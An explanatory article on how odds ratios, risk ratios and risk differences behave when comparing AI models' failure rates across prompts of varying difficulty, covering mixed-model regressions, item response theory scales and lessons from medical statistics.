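A change in the spread of risks can look like a change in the effect. In simulations for *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* (2026), a treatment multiplied each person's odds of an outcome by about 2.72 at every point in time, but the overall odds ratio rose over time because people's underlying frailty varied less and less. Similarly, if each new edition of a benchmark dropped the easiest and hardest prompts, the overall odds ratio between the same two models would tend to move away from 1, even if the odds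 ratio on each remaining prompt stayed the same.

### Why this is not confounding

According to Greenland and colleagues, an odds ratio of 9 in each category and 5.44 overall doesn't indicate a flaw in the comparison. They define confounding as a difference between the comparison group's outcome and the outcome the treated group would have had without the treatment. In their example there is no such difference, because 40% of the comparison group had the outcome and 40% of the treated group would have had it without treatment. The overall odds ratio of 2.25 is therefore exactly the treatment's effect on the treated group's odds. It would be biased only as an estimate of the odds ratio within each half of the population, which is 2.67.

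In a second version of the example, the comparison group still has 1,000 high-risk people but has 1,500 low-risk people instead of 1,000. Its overall risk falls from 40% to 36%, and the overall odds ratio rises to 2.67. This equals the odds ratio within each risk group, but it is wrong as an overall effect because the treatment still multiplies the treated group's overall odds by 2.25.

The equivalent mistake in AI evaluation would be to give the baseline model 500 extra easy prompts. An evaluator who tested for confounding by comparing the overall odds ratio with the category odds ratios would miss this problem, but would wrongly suspect one when both models had answered the same prompts. Epidemiologists often use a similar check, looking for a change in the estimate after they adjust for another variable, and Whitcomb and Naimi warn against relying on it for odds ratios. Counting how many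 prompts from each category each model answered is easier and safer.

Some writers call the gap a bias. Kenah (2023), in an earlier paper also titled *Rothman diagrams*, calls it "bias toward the null", meaning no effect. Greenland and colleagues' usage is clearer, because a number can be biased only as an estimate of a particular quantity. In the two-category example, 9 is the correct odds ratio for each category and 5.44 is correct for the whole set of prompts.

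### When failures are rare

A common rule is that odds ratios are harmless when the outcome is rare, and this is often true. For example, suppose the baseline model fails on 0.1% of prompts in one category and 0.5% in another of equal size, and the odds ratio is 3 in both. The overall odds ratio is then 2.99.

Even when failures are rare overall, the overall odds ratio can differ from the odds ratio in every category. Suppose 99% of prompts are easy, with a baseline failure rate of 0.1%, and 1% are hard, with a baseline failure rate of 50%. The odds ratio is 9 in both categories.

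| | Easy category (99% of prompts) | Hard category (1% of prompts) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline model's failure rate | 0.1% | 50% | 0.60% |
| New model's failure rate | 0.89% | 90% | 1.78% |
| Risk ratio | 8.9 | 1.8 | 2.98 |
| Odds ratio | 9 | 9 | 3.01 |

Both models fail on fewer than 2% of the prompts, yet the overall odds ratio is only a third of its value in each category. Because failures are rare overall, the overall odds ratio is close to the overall risk ratio, which is the average of the categories' risk ratios, weighted by each category's share of the baseline's failures. Hard prompts account for 83% of those failures, and their risk ratio is only 1.8. It can't exceed 2, because the baseline already fails on half of the hard prompts.

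Colnet and colleagues' example works the same way. Only 26 of the untreated people (2.4%) have the outcome, but 20 of them come from the high-risk group, which is a small part of the population.

Cummings requires the outcome to be rare in every group that matters before an odds ratio is read as a risk ratio. In his car crash example, 4% of the occupants die, and 83% of the deaths are in high-speed crashes. Seat belts halve the risk of death at both low and high speeds. The overall odds ratio is 0.49, close to the risk ratio of 0.50. But an odds ratio adjusted for speed, which estimates a single value for both kinds of crash, is 0.36. Anyone who saw that deaths were rare overall and read 0.36 as a risk ratio would think seat belts prevented 64% of deaths instead of 50%.

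A small category has little effect on the overall odds ratio if it supplies few of the failures. If only one prompt in 100,000 in the example above were hard, hard prompts would account for 0.5% of the baseline's failures, and the overall odds ratio would be 8.96.

Failures also have to be rare for both models. In one of Whitcomb and Naimi's cases, two groups have baseline risks of about 1% and 9%. The exposure raises these risks to 9% and 50%, so the odds ratio is 10 in both groups, but the overall odds ratio is 7.69.

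The formula for the curve gives a lower limit on the overall odds ratio. Suppose every category has the same odds ratio t, above 1, and the new model's failure rate is at most q in each. In each category, the risk ratio is t times the new model's rate of safe responses, divided by the baseline's rate of safe responses. The new model's rate of safe responses is at least 1 − q and the baseline's is at most 1, so the risk ratio is at least t(1 − q) in every category, and therefore overall. When the new model is worse, the odds ratio is higher than the risk ratio, so the overall odds ratio is between t(1 − q) and t. If the new model fails on no more than 5% of the prompts in any category, the overall odds ratio is at most 5% below t. In the example with 1% hard prompts, q is 90%, so the lower limit is only 0.9.

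## Odds ratios from regression models with prompt effects

Evaluators often compare two AI models with a regression that allows some prompts to be harder than others. If the regression is logistic, its odds ratio compares the models on a given prompt. That odds ratio is usually further from 1 than the odds ratio calculated from the models' overall failure rates, so readers who take it for an overall comparison will overestimate the gap.

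### Each prompt as its own category

Evaluators can divide prompts into ever narrower categories until each category is a single prompt. Suppose the two-category example has 1,000 prompts, half of them easy, and each model answers every prompt once. If the models' failures are independent within each category, both models fail on 5% of the easy prompts (10% × 50%) and 45% of the hard ones (50% × 90%), or 250 prompts in total. The same arithmetic gives the number of prompts on which only the first model fails, only the second fails, or neither fails.

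| | Baseline fails | Baseline passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model fails | 250 | 450 | 700 |
| New model passes | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The overall odds ratio, calculated from the totals, is 5.44. The paired odds ratio, also called the McNemar odds ratio, is the number of prompts that only the new model failed divided by the number that only the baseline failed, or 450/50 = 9. This calculation leaves out the 500 prompts on which the two models had the same result.

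To see why this works, take a prompt on which the new model's failure rate is p₁ and the baseline's is p₀. The chance that only the new model fails is p₁(1 − p₀), and the chance that only the baseline fails is p₀(1 − p₁). The first divided by the second is the odds ratio for that prompt. If every prompt has the same odds ratio t, the first chance is t times the second on each of them, and therefore also in total, however much the prompts vary in difficulty. (This assumes that one model's result on a prompt doesn't affect the other's, which is reasonable if evaluators run the models separately.)

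This distinction is unnecessary for the risk difference. Subtracting 50 from 450 and dividing by 1,000 gives 40 percentage points, the same as subtracting the overall failure rates.

The paired odds ratio matches the category value of 9 only because the example treats all prompts in a category as equally hard. In practice, some prompts in a category are harder than others, often for both models. Suppose this makes the models agree more often, so that both fail on 280 prompts, only the new model fails on 420, only the baseline fails on 20, and neither fails on 280. The failure rates in each category and overall can stay the same, which leaves those odds ratios at 9 and 5.44, but the paired odds ratio rises to 420/20 = 21.

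### Logistic regression and mixed models

A logistic regression describes the log odds of failure as a sum of terms. With a term for each category, it is

log odds of failure = aₖ + b × (1 for the new model, 0 for the baseline)

Here aₖ is the baseline's log odds of failure in category k, and b is the log odds ratio between the two models within a category. In the example, aₖ is −2.20 for easy prompts and 0 for hard ones, and b is 2.20, the logarithm of 9. Without the category terms, b falls to 1.69, the logarithm of 5.44.

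Replacing the category terms with a term for each prompt turns b into the log odds ratio for a given prompt. But fitting 1,000 free prompt terms would give an estimated odds ratio of 81 for the first table, instead of the correct 9. The 500 prompts on which the models agree do not affect the estimate of b, because each prompt's own term can fully account for its results. On the other 500, the best-fitting prompt term is −b/2, which makes the new model's odds of failure e^(b/2). The new model failed on 90% of these prompts, so e^(b/2) is 9 and the estimated odds ratio, e^b, is 81. The error shrinks as more models, or more runs of the same models, answer each prompt.

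A mixed model avoids the problem by treating the prompt terms as draws from a distribution, usually normal, and estimating that distribution's standard deviation, s. The coefficient b is still the log odds ratio for a given prompt, because the prompt term is the same for both AI models and cancels when one's log odds are subtracted from the other's.

*HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, recommends regressions of this type and comes with a software package. The framework nests repeated runs within test items, items within subdomains, and subdomains within domains. Estimates for small groups draw on data from the other groups, which Luettgau and colleagues say makes the method usable with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They also warn that "flat" regressions, which ignore this nesting, tend to overestimate effects. Even so, adding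 prompt terms to a flat logistic regression will often increase the odds ratio, because it then measures the gap on a given prompt.

### From the prompt's odds ratio to the overall one

A simple formula gives the approximate overall odds ratio when the odds ratio is the same on every prompt:

overall log odds ratio ≈ b / √(1 + 0.346 s²)

The table shows what this does to odds ratios of 2 and 10.

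| Standard deviation of prompt difficulty (s) | Overall value if each prompt's odds ratio is 2 | Overall value if each prompt's odds ratio is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The formula is usually traced to a 1988 paper by Zeger and colleagues. *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) credits that paper and a 1991 paper by Neuhaus and colleagues with finding such factors, which hold approximately over a range of values. In the mailing-list post *estimation of intercept in binomial glmer*, Bolker identifies 0.346 as the square of 16√3/(15π) and quotes a textbook's remark that the derivation "is not important".

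The formula's error comes from approximating the logistic curve, which turns log odds into probabilities, with a cumulative normal curve. The logistic curve at x is close to the cumulative standard normal curve at 0.588x, where 0.588 is 16√3/(15π). Averaging this cumulative normal curve over normally distributed difficulties gives exactly another cumulative normal curve, flatter by a factor of √(1 + 0.588² s²). Changing back to the logistic curve gives the formula.

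The formula assumes that prompt difficulties are normally distributed in log odds, that both models face the same difficulties, and that the odds ratio is the same on every prompt. *Estimation of logistic regression parameters for complex survey data* (2023) uses it under the same normal assumption, but for groups of survey respondents instead of prompts. Even when the assumptions hold, the averaged curve isn't exactly logistic, and *Analyzing Incomplete Discrete Longitudinal Clinical Trial Data* notes that it generally has no simple form. In 2003, Wang and Louis devised a different distribution of difficulties that gives an exact formula. As *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data* (2011) explains, their distribution makes both the conditional and the averaged curves logistic, with proportional coefficients.

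The approximation is good enough for a rough conversion. In data on toenail infections, where patients correspond to prompts, the textbook chapter *Marginal versus Random-effects Models* reports a standard deviation of 4.02 for the patient effects. The mixed model's coefficients are between 2.2 and 2.9 times those of a marginal regression, which averages over patients. The formula gives a ratio of 2.6 for every coefficient.

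The formula's error depends partly on how common failures are. Numerical integration with s = 2 and an odds ratio of 10 on every prompt gives an overall odds ratio of 4.1 if the two models fail on 33% and 67% of prompts, and 5.2 if they fail on 4% and 19%. The formula gives 4.4 in both cases. In the two-category example, where s is 1.1, the formula gives 6.3 instead of 5.44. About half of that error arises because a normal distribution is a poor approximation to two levels of difficulty.

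### What 400 points mean on CAISI's scale

CAISI's capability charts, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task, rely on item response theory. Psychologists developed this method to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same set of answers. In the appendix to the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI gives each AI model i a capability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance of success is

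pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic curve. When two models attempt the same task, δⱼ cancels, so the difference between their capabilities is the log odds ratio for that task. A gap of 400 points is 2.3 units of θ, the logarithm of 10. CAISI fitted the overall chart to results from 35 models on 15 benchmarks and fitted the chart of cyber capabilities separately.

The tenfold increase therefore applies to the odds on each task, and the overall odds increase by less. CAISI doesn't report how widely the difficulties vary, but s = 2 is a useful illustration. With that spread, a model that has a 50% chance on a task of average difficulty has an 88% chance on a task one standard deviation easier and a 12% chance on a task one standard deviation harder. Under the formula, gaining 400 points would multiply its overall odds by about 4.4. By numerical integration, a model that solved half the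 tasks before the gain would solve about 81% of them afterward. Applying the tenfold increase directly to the overall odds would give 91%.

The equation also assumes that the gap between two models is the same on every task. In CAISI's assessment, the overall odds ratio calculated from the raw scores varies between benchmarks. On the hacking challenges of CTF-Archive-Diamond, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved 65.6% and GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, an odds ratio of 2.9. On the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, they scored 92.9% and 91.4%, an odds ratio of 1.2. The odds ratios may differ because Mythos Preview has a larger advantage in hacking than in science, but the spread of difficulty could also differ between the two benchmarks, and the GPQA scores are uncertain by about 2 points each. A difference on CAISI's scale is a reasonable summary of many benchmarks, but converting it into a difference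 in scores on any one of them requires the task difficulties.

### Mixed models in current evaluations

NIST has promoted mixed models for AI evaluation since February 2026, when it published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3). In this report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use mixed models to evaluate 22 language models on three benchmarks. They distinguish benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, its performance on all the similar questions the benchmark could have included. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without a clear difference in generalised accuracy, because the choice of questions adds uncertainty to the latter.

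The same analysis shows that the spread of difficulty varies even between tests with similar average scores. The announcement, NIST's *New Report*, compares two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%, one about simple tables of data and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. Performance varied more from question to question on the table task, while the models' repeated answers to the same question were less consistent on the logic task. The same odds ratio on every question would therefore produce a smaller overall odds ratio on the table task than on the logic task.

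*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies the approach to AI agents, fitting a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on nine benchmarks. The regression has terms for each task, for the scaffold (the software that lets an AI model act as an agent), and for how well particular AI models and scaffolds work together. A comparison of two AI models on the regression's underlying scale holds all of these fixed, so it is even more specific than a comparison on a given prompt.

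The gap between prompt-level and overall odds ratios is easiest to see in a study of ChatGPT. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested GPT-5.3 Instant through both the chat interface and the API, the connection software developers use. They ran each prompt three times, with and without web search, and fitted logistic mixed models with a term for each prompt. The table gives their results on 203 multiple-choice questions from SafetyBench. The odds ratios are for correct answers, so a value below 1 means worse performance. The overall odds ratios are calculated from the accuracies.

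| Comparison | Accuracy | Difference | Overall odds ratio | Mixed model's odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API to chat, no search | 88.5% → 85.9% | −2.6 points | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| API without search to API with search | 88.5% → 80.6% | −7.9 points | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| API to chat, both with search | 80.6% → 84.4% | +3.8 points | 1.30 | 2.15 |

Encarnación and colleagues read the odds ratio of 0.53 as a risk ratio when they say that, for any given prompt, the chat interface is "roughly half as likely" as the API to give the correct answer. Overall, chat responses were 97% as likely as API responses to be correct. If the API answers a prompt correctly 95% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.53 implies that the chat interface does so 91% of the time. If the API is right 50% of the time, the implied figure for chat is 35%. The chance of a correct answer falls by almost half only on prompts that the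 API nearly always gets wrong.

Solving the formula for the standard deviation gives values between 4.3 and 4.6 for the three comparisons. This spread is very wide but plausible, because the model was so consistent. Without search, the API gave the same answer in all three runs on about 94% of the SafetyBench questions. So the model almost always got a question right or almost always got it wrong for most questions, and these two groups are far apart in log odds. The more consistently models answer each prompt, the further the prompt-level odds ratio tends to be from the overall one. The prompt-level ratio also depends heavily on the assumed normal distribution, since three runs can't distinguish a 99% chance of a correct answer from a 99.99% chance.

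*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question without odds ratios. It compares API and chatbot access for seven systems on nine benchmarks, using a linear probability mixed model. This model has a term for each test item but models the probability of a correct answer instead of its log odds. Its main coefficient is a difference in percentage points, and on average the API scored 3.4 points higher.

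A linear model can predict probabilities below 0% or above 100%, and the gap it estimates can't hold for an item that every system always gets right. But when each item is tested equally often through both forms of access, adding or removing item terms doesn't change what the coefficient measures, so readers can compare it with results from other studies. For GPT-5.3 Instant, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 2.4 points, close to the 2.6 and 2.8 points that Encarnación and colleagues found on their two benchmarks without search. The benchmarks differ, so the match may be partly luck, but an odds ratio of 0.53 couldn't be compared with 2.4 points without further calculation.

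### Why odds ratios from different regressions are not comparable

Three evaluators could analyze the same 2,000 responses, from the second set of paired results above, without error and report different odds ratios. The odds ratio would be 5.44 for an evaluator who leaves out prompt difficulty, 9 for one who includes category terms, and 21 for one who compares the models prompt by prompt.

Conditional and marginal odds ratios are different quantities, and Daniel and colleagues point out that each set of terms in the regression also defines a different conditional odds ratio. *Nonparanormal Adjusted Marginal Inference* (Dandl and Hothorn, 2025) makes the same point about clinical trials, where adding variables that predict the outcome strengthens the estimated effect, so estimates from regressions with different variables aren't directly comparable. Daniel and colleagues also object to using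 "adjusted" and "conditional" as synonyms, since researchers can adjust for differences in difficulty and still report a marginal measure.

In AI evaluation, an increase in the reported odds ratio from one year to the next could therefore come entirely from a change in the regression. Two published odds ratios can be compared safely only if both regressions contain the same terms and the prompts vary in difficulty to a similar degree within the groups those terms define. *The Use of Covariate Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2023) explains that the conditional odds ratio changes when the regression changes, while the marginal one stays the same. But the marginal odds ratio varies with the prompt mix, which is why some statisticians prefer conditional odds ratios.

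All of these odds ratios equal 1 if the two models have the same failure rate on every prompt. Any of them can therefore be used to test for any difference, even though they give different values for its size.

### Recovering overall failure rates from a regression

Evaluators who use a logistic regression can still report an overall risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio. They use the fitted regression to predict the failure rates of the new model and the baseline on every prompt. They then average each model's predictions to get its overall failure rate, and calculate the measure from the two overall rates.

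In the two-category example, the regression with category terms predicts exactly the failure rates observed in each category. Averaging each model's predicted rates across the categories gives the overall rates of 30% and 70%, from which we can calculate the overall risk ratio, odds ratio and risk difference. The regression's coefficient gives only the odds ratio within each category, which is 9.

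The order of the steps matters, because averaging the difficulties first and then making one prediction for a prompt of average difficulty gives the wrong overall failure rates. The average of the two category terms is −1.10, which gives failure rates of 25% and 75%. The risk difference would then be 50 points instead of 40, and the odds ratio would still be 9. Applying the odds ratio of 9 to the baseline's overall rate of 30% is also wrong, and gives 79% for the new model instead of 70%. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* warns of the corresponding mistake in medicine, where using the average conditional log odds ratio in place of the marginal one exaggerates the benefit of an effective treatment.

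In general, the marginal odds ratio can't be calculated from the coefficient alone. *Transportability of model-based estimands in evidence synthesis* (2022) explains that the calculation usually requires numerical integration or simulation over the characteristics of the population. For a fixed set of prompts, the evaluator averages over the prompts, which gives a counterpart of NIST's benchmark accuracy. For generalised accuracy, the evaluator instead averages over the estimated distribution of difficulty, for example by simulating many new prompts from it.

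Daniel and colleagues credit the method to a 2008 paper by Zhang and call it simple but surprisingly often ignored. It has become more prominent in medicine since then. Wüthrich and Hothorn (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Marginal and Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, call the same steps standardisation and G-computation, and note that the US Food and Drug Administration highlighted the method in its 2023 guidance. *On estimands in sequential target trial emulation* recommends choosing the overall quantity first and then estimating it with averaged predictions, so that the regression's coefficients don't determine what the study measures. Dandl and Hothorn instead build a regression in which one coefficient is the marginal log odds ratio, even though the regression also uses other variables to improve precision. Wüthrich and Hothorn extend this to effects that vary between patients. For an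 evaluator who wants several measures, averaging predictions is probably easier.

If both models have answered every prompt equally often, evaluators can find the overall failure rates by counting failures, without a regression. An ordinary logistic regression with a term for the model always predicts the same total number of failures for each model as the evaluators observed. Even the faulty regression that puts the odds ratio at 81 predicts average failure rates of 30% and 70%, the same rates that counting gives.

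Predictions are more useful when some results are missing. CAISI used item response theory to estimate DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 32%, from a subset of the challenges. If the subset was easier than the whole benchmark, the raw score would be too high, and the estimated difficulties can correct for that. The correction depends on the regression, so it could still be wrong if the challenges that are hard for DeepSeek's model differ from those that are hard for the other models.

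## Which measure stays the same from one category to the next

The difference between two models can be the same in every prompt category on one measure but vary across categories on another. Statisticians call this variation effect heterogeneity. In the two-category example, the risk difference is 40 points and the odds ratio is 9 for both easy and hard prompts, but the risk ratio is 5 for easy prompts and 1.8 for hard ones.

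If the two models differ and the baseline's failure rate varies between categories, at least one measure has to vary. Suppose the baseline fails on 10% of prompts in one category and the new model fails on 20%. In a second category, where the baseline fails on 50%, a constant risk difference would put the new model at 60% and a constant risk ratio would put it at 100%. It can't be at both. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* makes the same point about patients: when a treatment works, any trait that changes a patient's baseline risk also changes the size of the effect on at least one scale. (The risk difference and the odds ratio can both be constant across two categories, as they are in the example, but not across three with different baseline rates. At a baseline rate of 30%, an odds ratio of 9 gives a difference of 49 points instead of 40.)

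A measure that stays constant across categories is useful because it lets people predict results they don't have. *Count the living or the dead?* (2023), a blog post, describes a study in which a drug doubled the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) from 1% to 2%. A doctor is considering the drug for a patient whose risk without it is 5%. If the risk ratio is the same for this patient, the risk with the drug is 10%. If the odds ratio is the same, the risk is 9.6%, and if the survival ratio is the same, it is 6%. An evaluator has the same problem when the baseline model has been tested in a prompt category but the new model hasn't.

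### Three ways a model could change

The right measure to carry over from one category to another depends on how the new model came to differ from the baseline. Three invented mechanisms illustrate this, each applied to a category where the baseline fails on 10% of prompts and one where it fails on 50%.

In the first, the developer adds a filter that blocks 60% of failing responses and no safe ones. Failures fall to 40% of their previous number in both categories, so each has a risk ratio of 0.4.

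In the second case, a bug removes the model's safeguards from a random fifth of conversations, and the model always fails without them. In both categories, 80% of the responses that would have been safe stay safe, so the safe-response ratio is 0.8.

In the third, the model gives each request a hidden score for danger and refuses if the score is above a threshold. The score is the category's average plus random noise, and the developer raises the threshold to make the model more helpful. If the noise follows a logistic distribution, the log odds of failure equal the threshold minus the category's average score. Raising the threshold by 1.1 units, the logarithm of 3, therefore triples the odds of failure in both categories.

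| Mechanism | Failure rates | Risk difference | Risk ratio | Safe-response ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 10% → 4% | −6 points | 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.375 |
| Filter | 50% → 20% | −30 points | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.25 |
| Bug | 10% → 28% | +18 points | 2.8 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Bug | 50% → 60% | +10 points | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Higher threshold | 10% → 25% | +15 points | 2.5 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Higher threshold | 50% → 75% | +25 points | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

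Suppose an evaluator has tested both models in the first category but only the baseline in the second. The next table shows the failure rate predicted from each measure for the new model in the second category.

| Mechanism | Constant risk difference | Constant risk ratio | Constant safe-response ratio | Constant odds ratio | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 44% | 20% | 47% | 27% | 20% |
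| Bug | 68% | 140% | 60% | 78% | 60% |
| Higher threshold | 65% | 125% | 58% | 75% | 75% |

The errors are large, and two of the predictions are impossible. The risk difference is wrong for all three mechanisms.

The choice of measure also affects grades. MLCommons grades a chatbot on each hazard by the ratio of its failure rate to a reference rate. If the reference rates were 10% on one hazard and 50% on another, a system that matched the reference except for the bug would have risk ratios of 2.8 and 1.2. It would earn Fair on the first and Good on the second, although the bug affected the same share of conversations in both.

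Each of these constant values depends on strong assumptions. A filter trained mainly on weapons requests would probably catch a larger share of failures there than elsewhere, so the risk ratio would vary. The threshold mechanism keeps the odds ratio constant only if the noise has a particular distribution. With normally distributed noise, a shift that moved the second category from 50% to 75% would move the first from 10% to 27%, so the odds ratio would be 3 in the second category and 3.4 in the first. The noise must also include the differences in difficulty between prompts within a category, or averaging over the prompts will make the two odds ratios unequal.

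An update can also combine these mechanisms. Suppose it fixes 60% of the baseline's failures but turns 20% of its safe responses into failures. The failure rate rises from 10% to 22% in one category and falls from 50% to 30% in the other. The new model is worse in the first category and better in the second by every measure, so none is constant. Many real updates probably work like this, since retraining a model tends to fix some responses and break others.

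### Counting failures or successes

The filter and the bug match the advice Mindel Sheps gave in 1958 on whether to count failures or successes. She recommended dividing by the number of people the treatment could have affected. *Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2022) explains this with her examples. A polio vaccine can help only people who would otherwise have caught polio, so one minus the risk ratio is the share of them it protects. Smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have lived, so one minus the survival ratio is the share of them it kills. Both calculations assume that the vaccine never causes polio and that smoking never saves a life. W.S. Abbott, an entomologist, had proposed the same calculation for insect sprays in 1925, and researchers in several fields have since rediscovered it.

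In *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) turn Sheps's advice into a causal model. They imagine hidden traits, called switches, that determine whether a treatment changes a person's outcome. If one type of switch accounts for the whole effect, is equally common in two groups, and is unrelated to baseline risk, then one version of the risk ratio is the same in both groups. For example, if penicillin causes a severe allergic reaction in everyone with a certain gene, the survival ratio is the same in any two groups where the gene is equally common, even if other causes of allergic reactions are more common in one of them.

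Huitfeldt and colleagues give the example of a Covid-19 vaccine that an Israeli study linked to a small increase in myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, with a risk ratio of 3.2. A doctor who applied this ratio to a patient with a 1% baseline risk would predict a 3.2% risk after vaccination. Using the study's survival ratio of 0.999973, the doctor would predict about 1.003%. They find the lower figure much more realistic, though they accept that the people susceptible to the vaccine might also have a higher baseline risk, in which case the true figure would be above 1.003%.

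Sheps's rule is to use the risk ratio for treatments that reduce risk and the survival ratio for treatments that increase it. The rule is less reliable for AI models. Suppose the baseline has the filter described above and the new model doesn't, and the failure rate rises from 4% to 10% in one category and from 20% to 50% in the other. The new model is worse, so under the rule we would use the safe-response ratio, which is 0.94 in the first category and 0.63 in the second, even though the risk ratio is 2.5 in both.

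Huitfeldt and colleagues give a biological reason to think such cases are rare in medicine. No human ancestor took penicillin, so natural selection could not remove genes that matter only when someone takes it. A gene that prevented all allergic reactions in people who didn't take penicillin would have spread to everyone long ago. This reasoning requires a default state, such as not taking a drug, and they concede that it gives no preferred measure for a variable such as sex, which has no default. A comparison of two AI models has no default state either, because developers remove safeguards as well as add them. An evaluator who knows what changed between the models should use that knowledge, rather than the direction of the effect, to choose a measure.

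### The case for the odds ratio

Doi, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2020), in *Questionable utility of the relative risk in clinical research*, argue that medical researchers should replace the risk ratio with the odds ratio, mainly because the risk ratio depends on how common the outcome is. In their hypothetical data, 77% of people with lung cancer smoked at least ten cigarettes a day, compared with 58% of people without it, which gives an odds ratio of 2.4. When they keep these two percentages fixed and raise the share of the population with cancer from 10% to 90%, the risk ratio falls from 2.2 to 1.1 while the odds ratio stays the same.

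This calculation is correct but circular, because keeping the two smoking percentages fixed is mathematically the same as keeping the odds ratio fixed. If smoking instead multiplied every person's risk by the same number, the percentages would change as cancer became more common, and so would the odds ratio. The same thing happens with the filter, whose odds ratio is 0.375 in one category and 0.25 in the other.

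Supporters of the odds ratio also value its symmetry, because they don't have to choose between counting failures and counting successes, which is especially convenient before the results are in. But in these cases the choice reflects a real difference in how the models changed, because a filter acts only on failures and the bug acts only on safe responses.

A large risk ratio can imply a failure rate above 100% in a category with a high baseline rate, which is a good reason not to carry it over to one. The odds ratio avoids this problem, which is another argument made for it, but so does the switch relative risk, which Huitfeldt and colleagues recommend. The switch relative risk equals the risk ratio if the treatment reduces risk and the ratio of safe-response rates if it increases risk. Whichever ratio it uses is below 1, so it always gives a possible rate.

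The switch relative risk and the odds ratio lead to very different predictions for categories where the baseline model almost never fails. If the odds ratio is constant, the new model would almost never fail there either. If the safe-response ratio is constant at 0.8, the new model would fail about 20% of the time. Evaluators can therefore learn a lot about the mechanism from these categories, although risk ratios and odds ratios are hardest to estimate there.

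Any odds ratio is possible at any baseline rate, a property statisticians call variation independence. The odds ratio could therefore, in principle, be the same for every patient or prompt, and some statisticians see this as a reason to expect it to vary less than other measures. Wang (2022), in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations*, replies that this argument confuses two properties, because variation independence shows only that a constant odds ratio is possible, not that real effects follow that pattern.

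Huitfeldt and colleagues go further with what they call an impossibility theorem: two groups don't necessarily have the same odds ratio just because they have the same mix of the traits that determine how people respond to a treatment. If they did, the two groups combined would also have that odds ratio, since the combined group has the same mix. But the combined odds ratio is different unless the treatment has no effect or the groups have the same baseline risk, and in either case every measure is constant.

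The threshold mechanism can still produce a constant odds ratio. Raising the threshold turns 15 of every 90 safe responses into failures in the first category (17%) and 25 of every 50 in the second (50%). More responses change in the second category because more of its danger scores are just above the old threshold. The theorem doesn't apply because the two categories respond differently to the change. This mechanism plausibly describes a model that developers have retrained to refuse less, though the noise need not be logistic.

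Critics also object that the overall odds ratio depends on the population. According to Chandler and Ishak (2026), in *Reframing Population-Adjusted Indirect Comparisons as a Transportability Problem*, this is generally true even when traits modify the effect of every treatment in the same way. They find that conditional effects are easier to carry from one population to another. Supporters of the odds ratio usually mean the conditional one, so this objection mostly applies to people who carry over the overall one. But even a conditional odds ratio can change with the spread of risk factors that the regression leaves out, as *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* points out.

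### The case for the risk difference

Colnet and colleagues prefer the risk difference for another reason: its overall value depends only on the category values and the prompt mix. They prove that no other collapsible measure has this property, except rescaled versions of the risk difference. The overall risk ratio also depends on how the baseline's failures are spread over the categories.

This makes the risk difference easier to re-weight to a different prompt mix, but it doesn't mean the difference is likely to be constant. For yes-or-no outcomes, the proof covers only the baseline rates at which the given differences are possible. For example, an increase of 40 points is impossible if the baseline failure rate is already above 60%.

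Colnet and colleagues illustrate the problem with Russian roulette, an example from Huitfeldt. Suppose researchers make a random group of people play once and count the deaths over the next 28 days. The game kills one player in six, but it can't add a death among people who would have died in that time anyway. It raises the death rate by 17 percentage points if nobody would otherwise have died, but by only 8 if half would have. The survival ratio is 5/6 in both cases.

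For treatments that only harm or only help, Colnet and colleagues agree with Sheps about which measure describes the effect within a group, so their case for the risk difference is compatible with her argument. The risk difference is convenient for combining categories that evaluators have already tested, but predicting the result in an untested category requires some knowledge of the mechanism.

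### Evidence from medical trials

Medical researchers have tried to answer this question using meta-analyses, which combine several trials of the same treatment and so show how much each measure varies between trials. Zhao, Slate and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes*, recalculated 64,929 meta-analyses from Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical evidence. They used I², a statistic that estimates the percentage of the variation between trials that comes from real differences rather than chance.

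With the most common method, I² was zero in 48% of the meta-analyses for the risk difference and in about 56% for the risk ratio and the odds ratio. I² was more than one percentage point higher for the risk difference than for the ratios in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and more than one point lower in 10 to 15%. The result was similar in the subset of 3,125 meta-analyses that included only the largest from each review.

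These results suggest that the risk difference varies more than either ratio, but they don't favour one ratio over the other. The two ratios are nearly equal when the outcome is rare, as it is in many trials. Zhao and colleagues describe their findings as supporting evidence only, partly because I² is unreliable with few trials and tends to rise with trial size.

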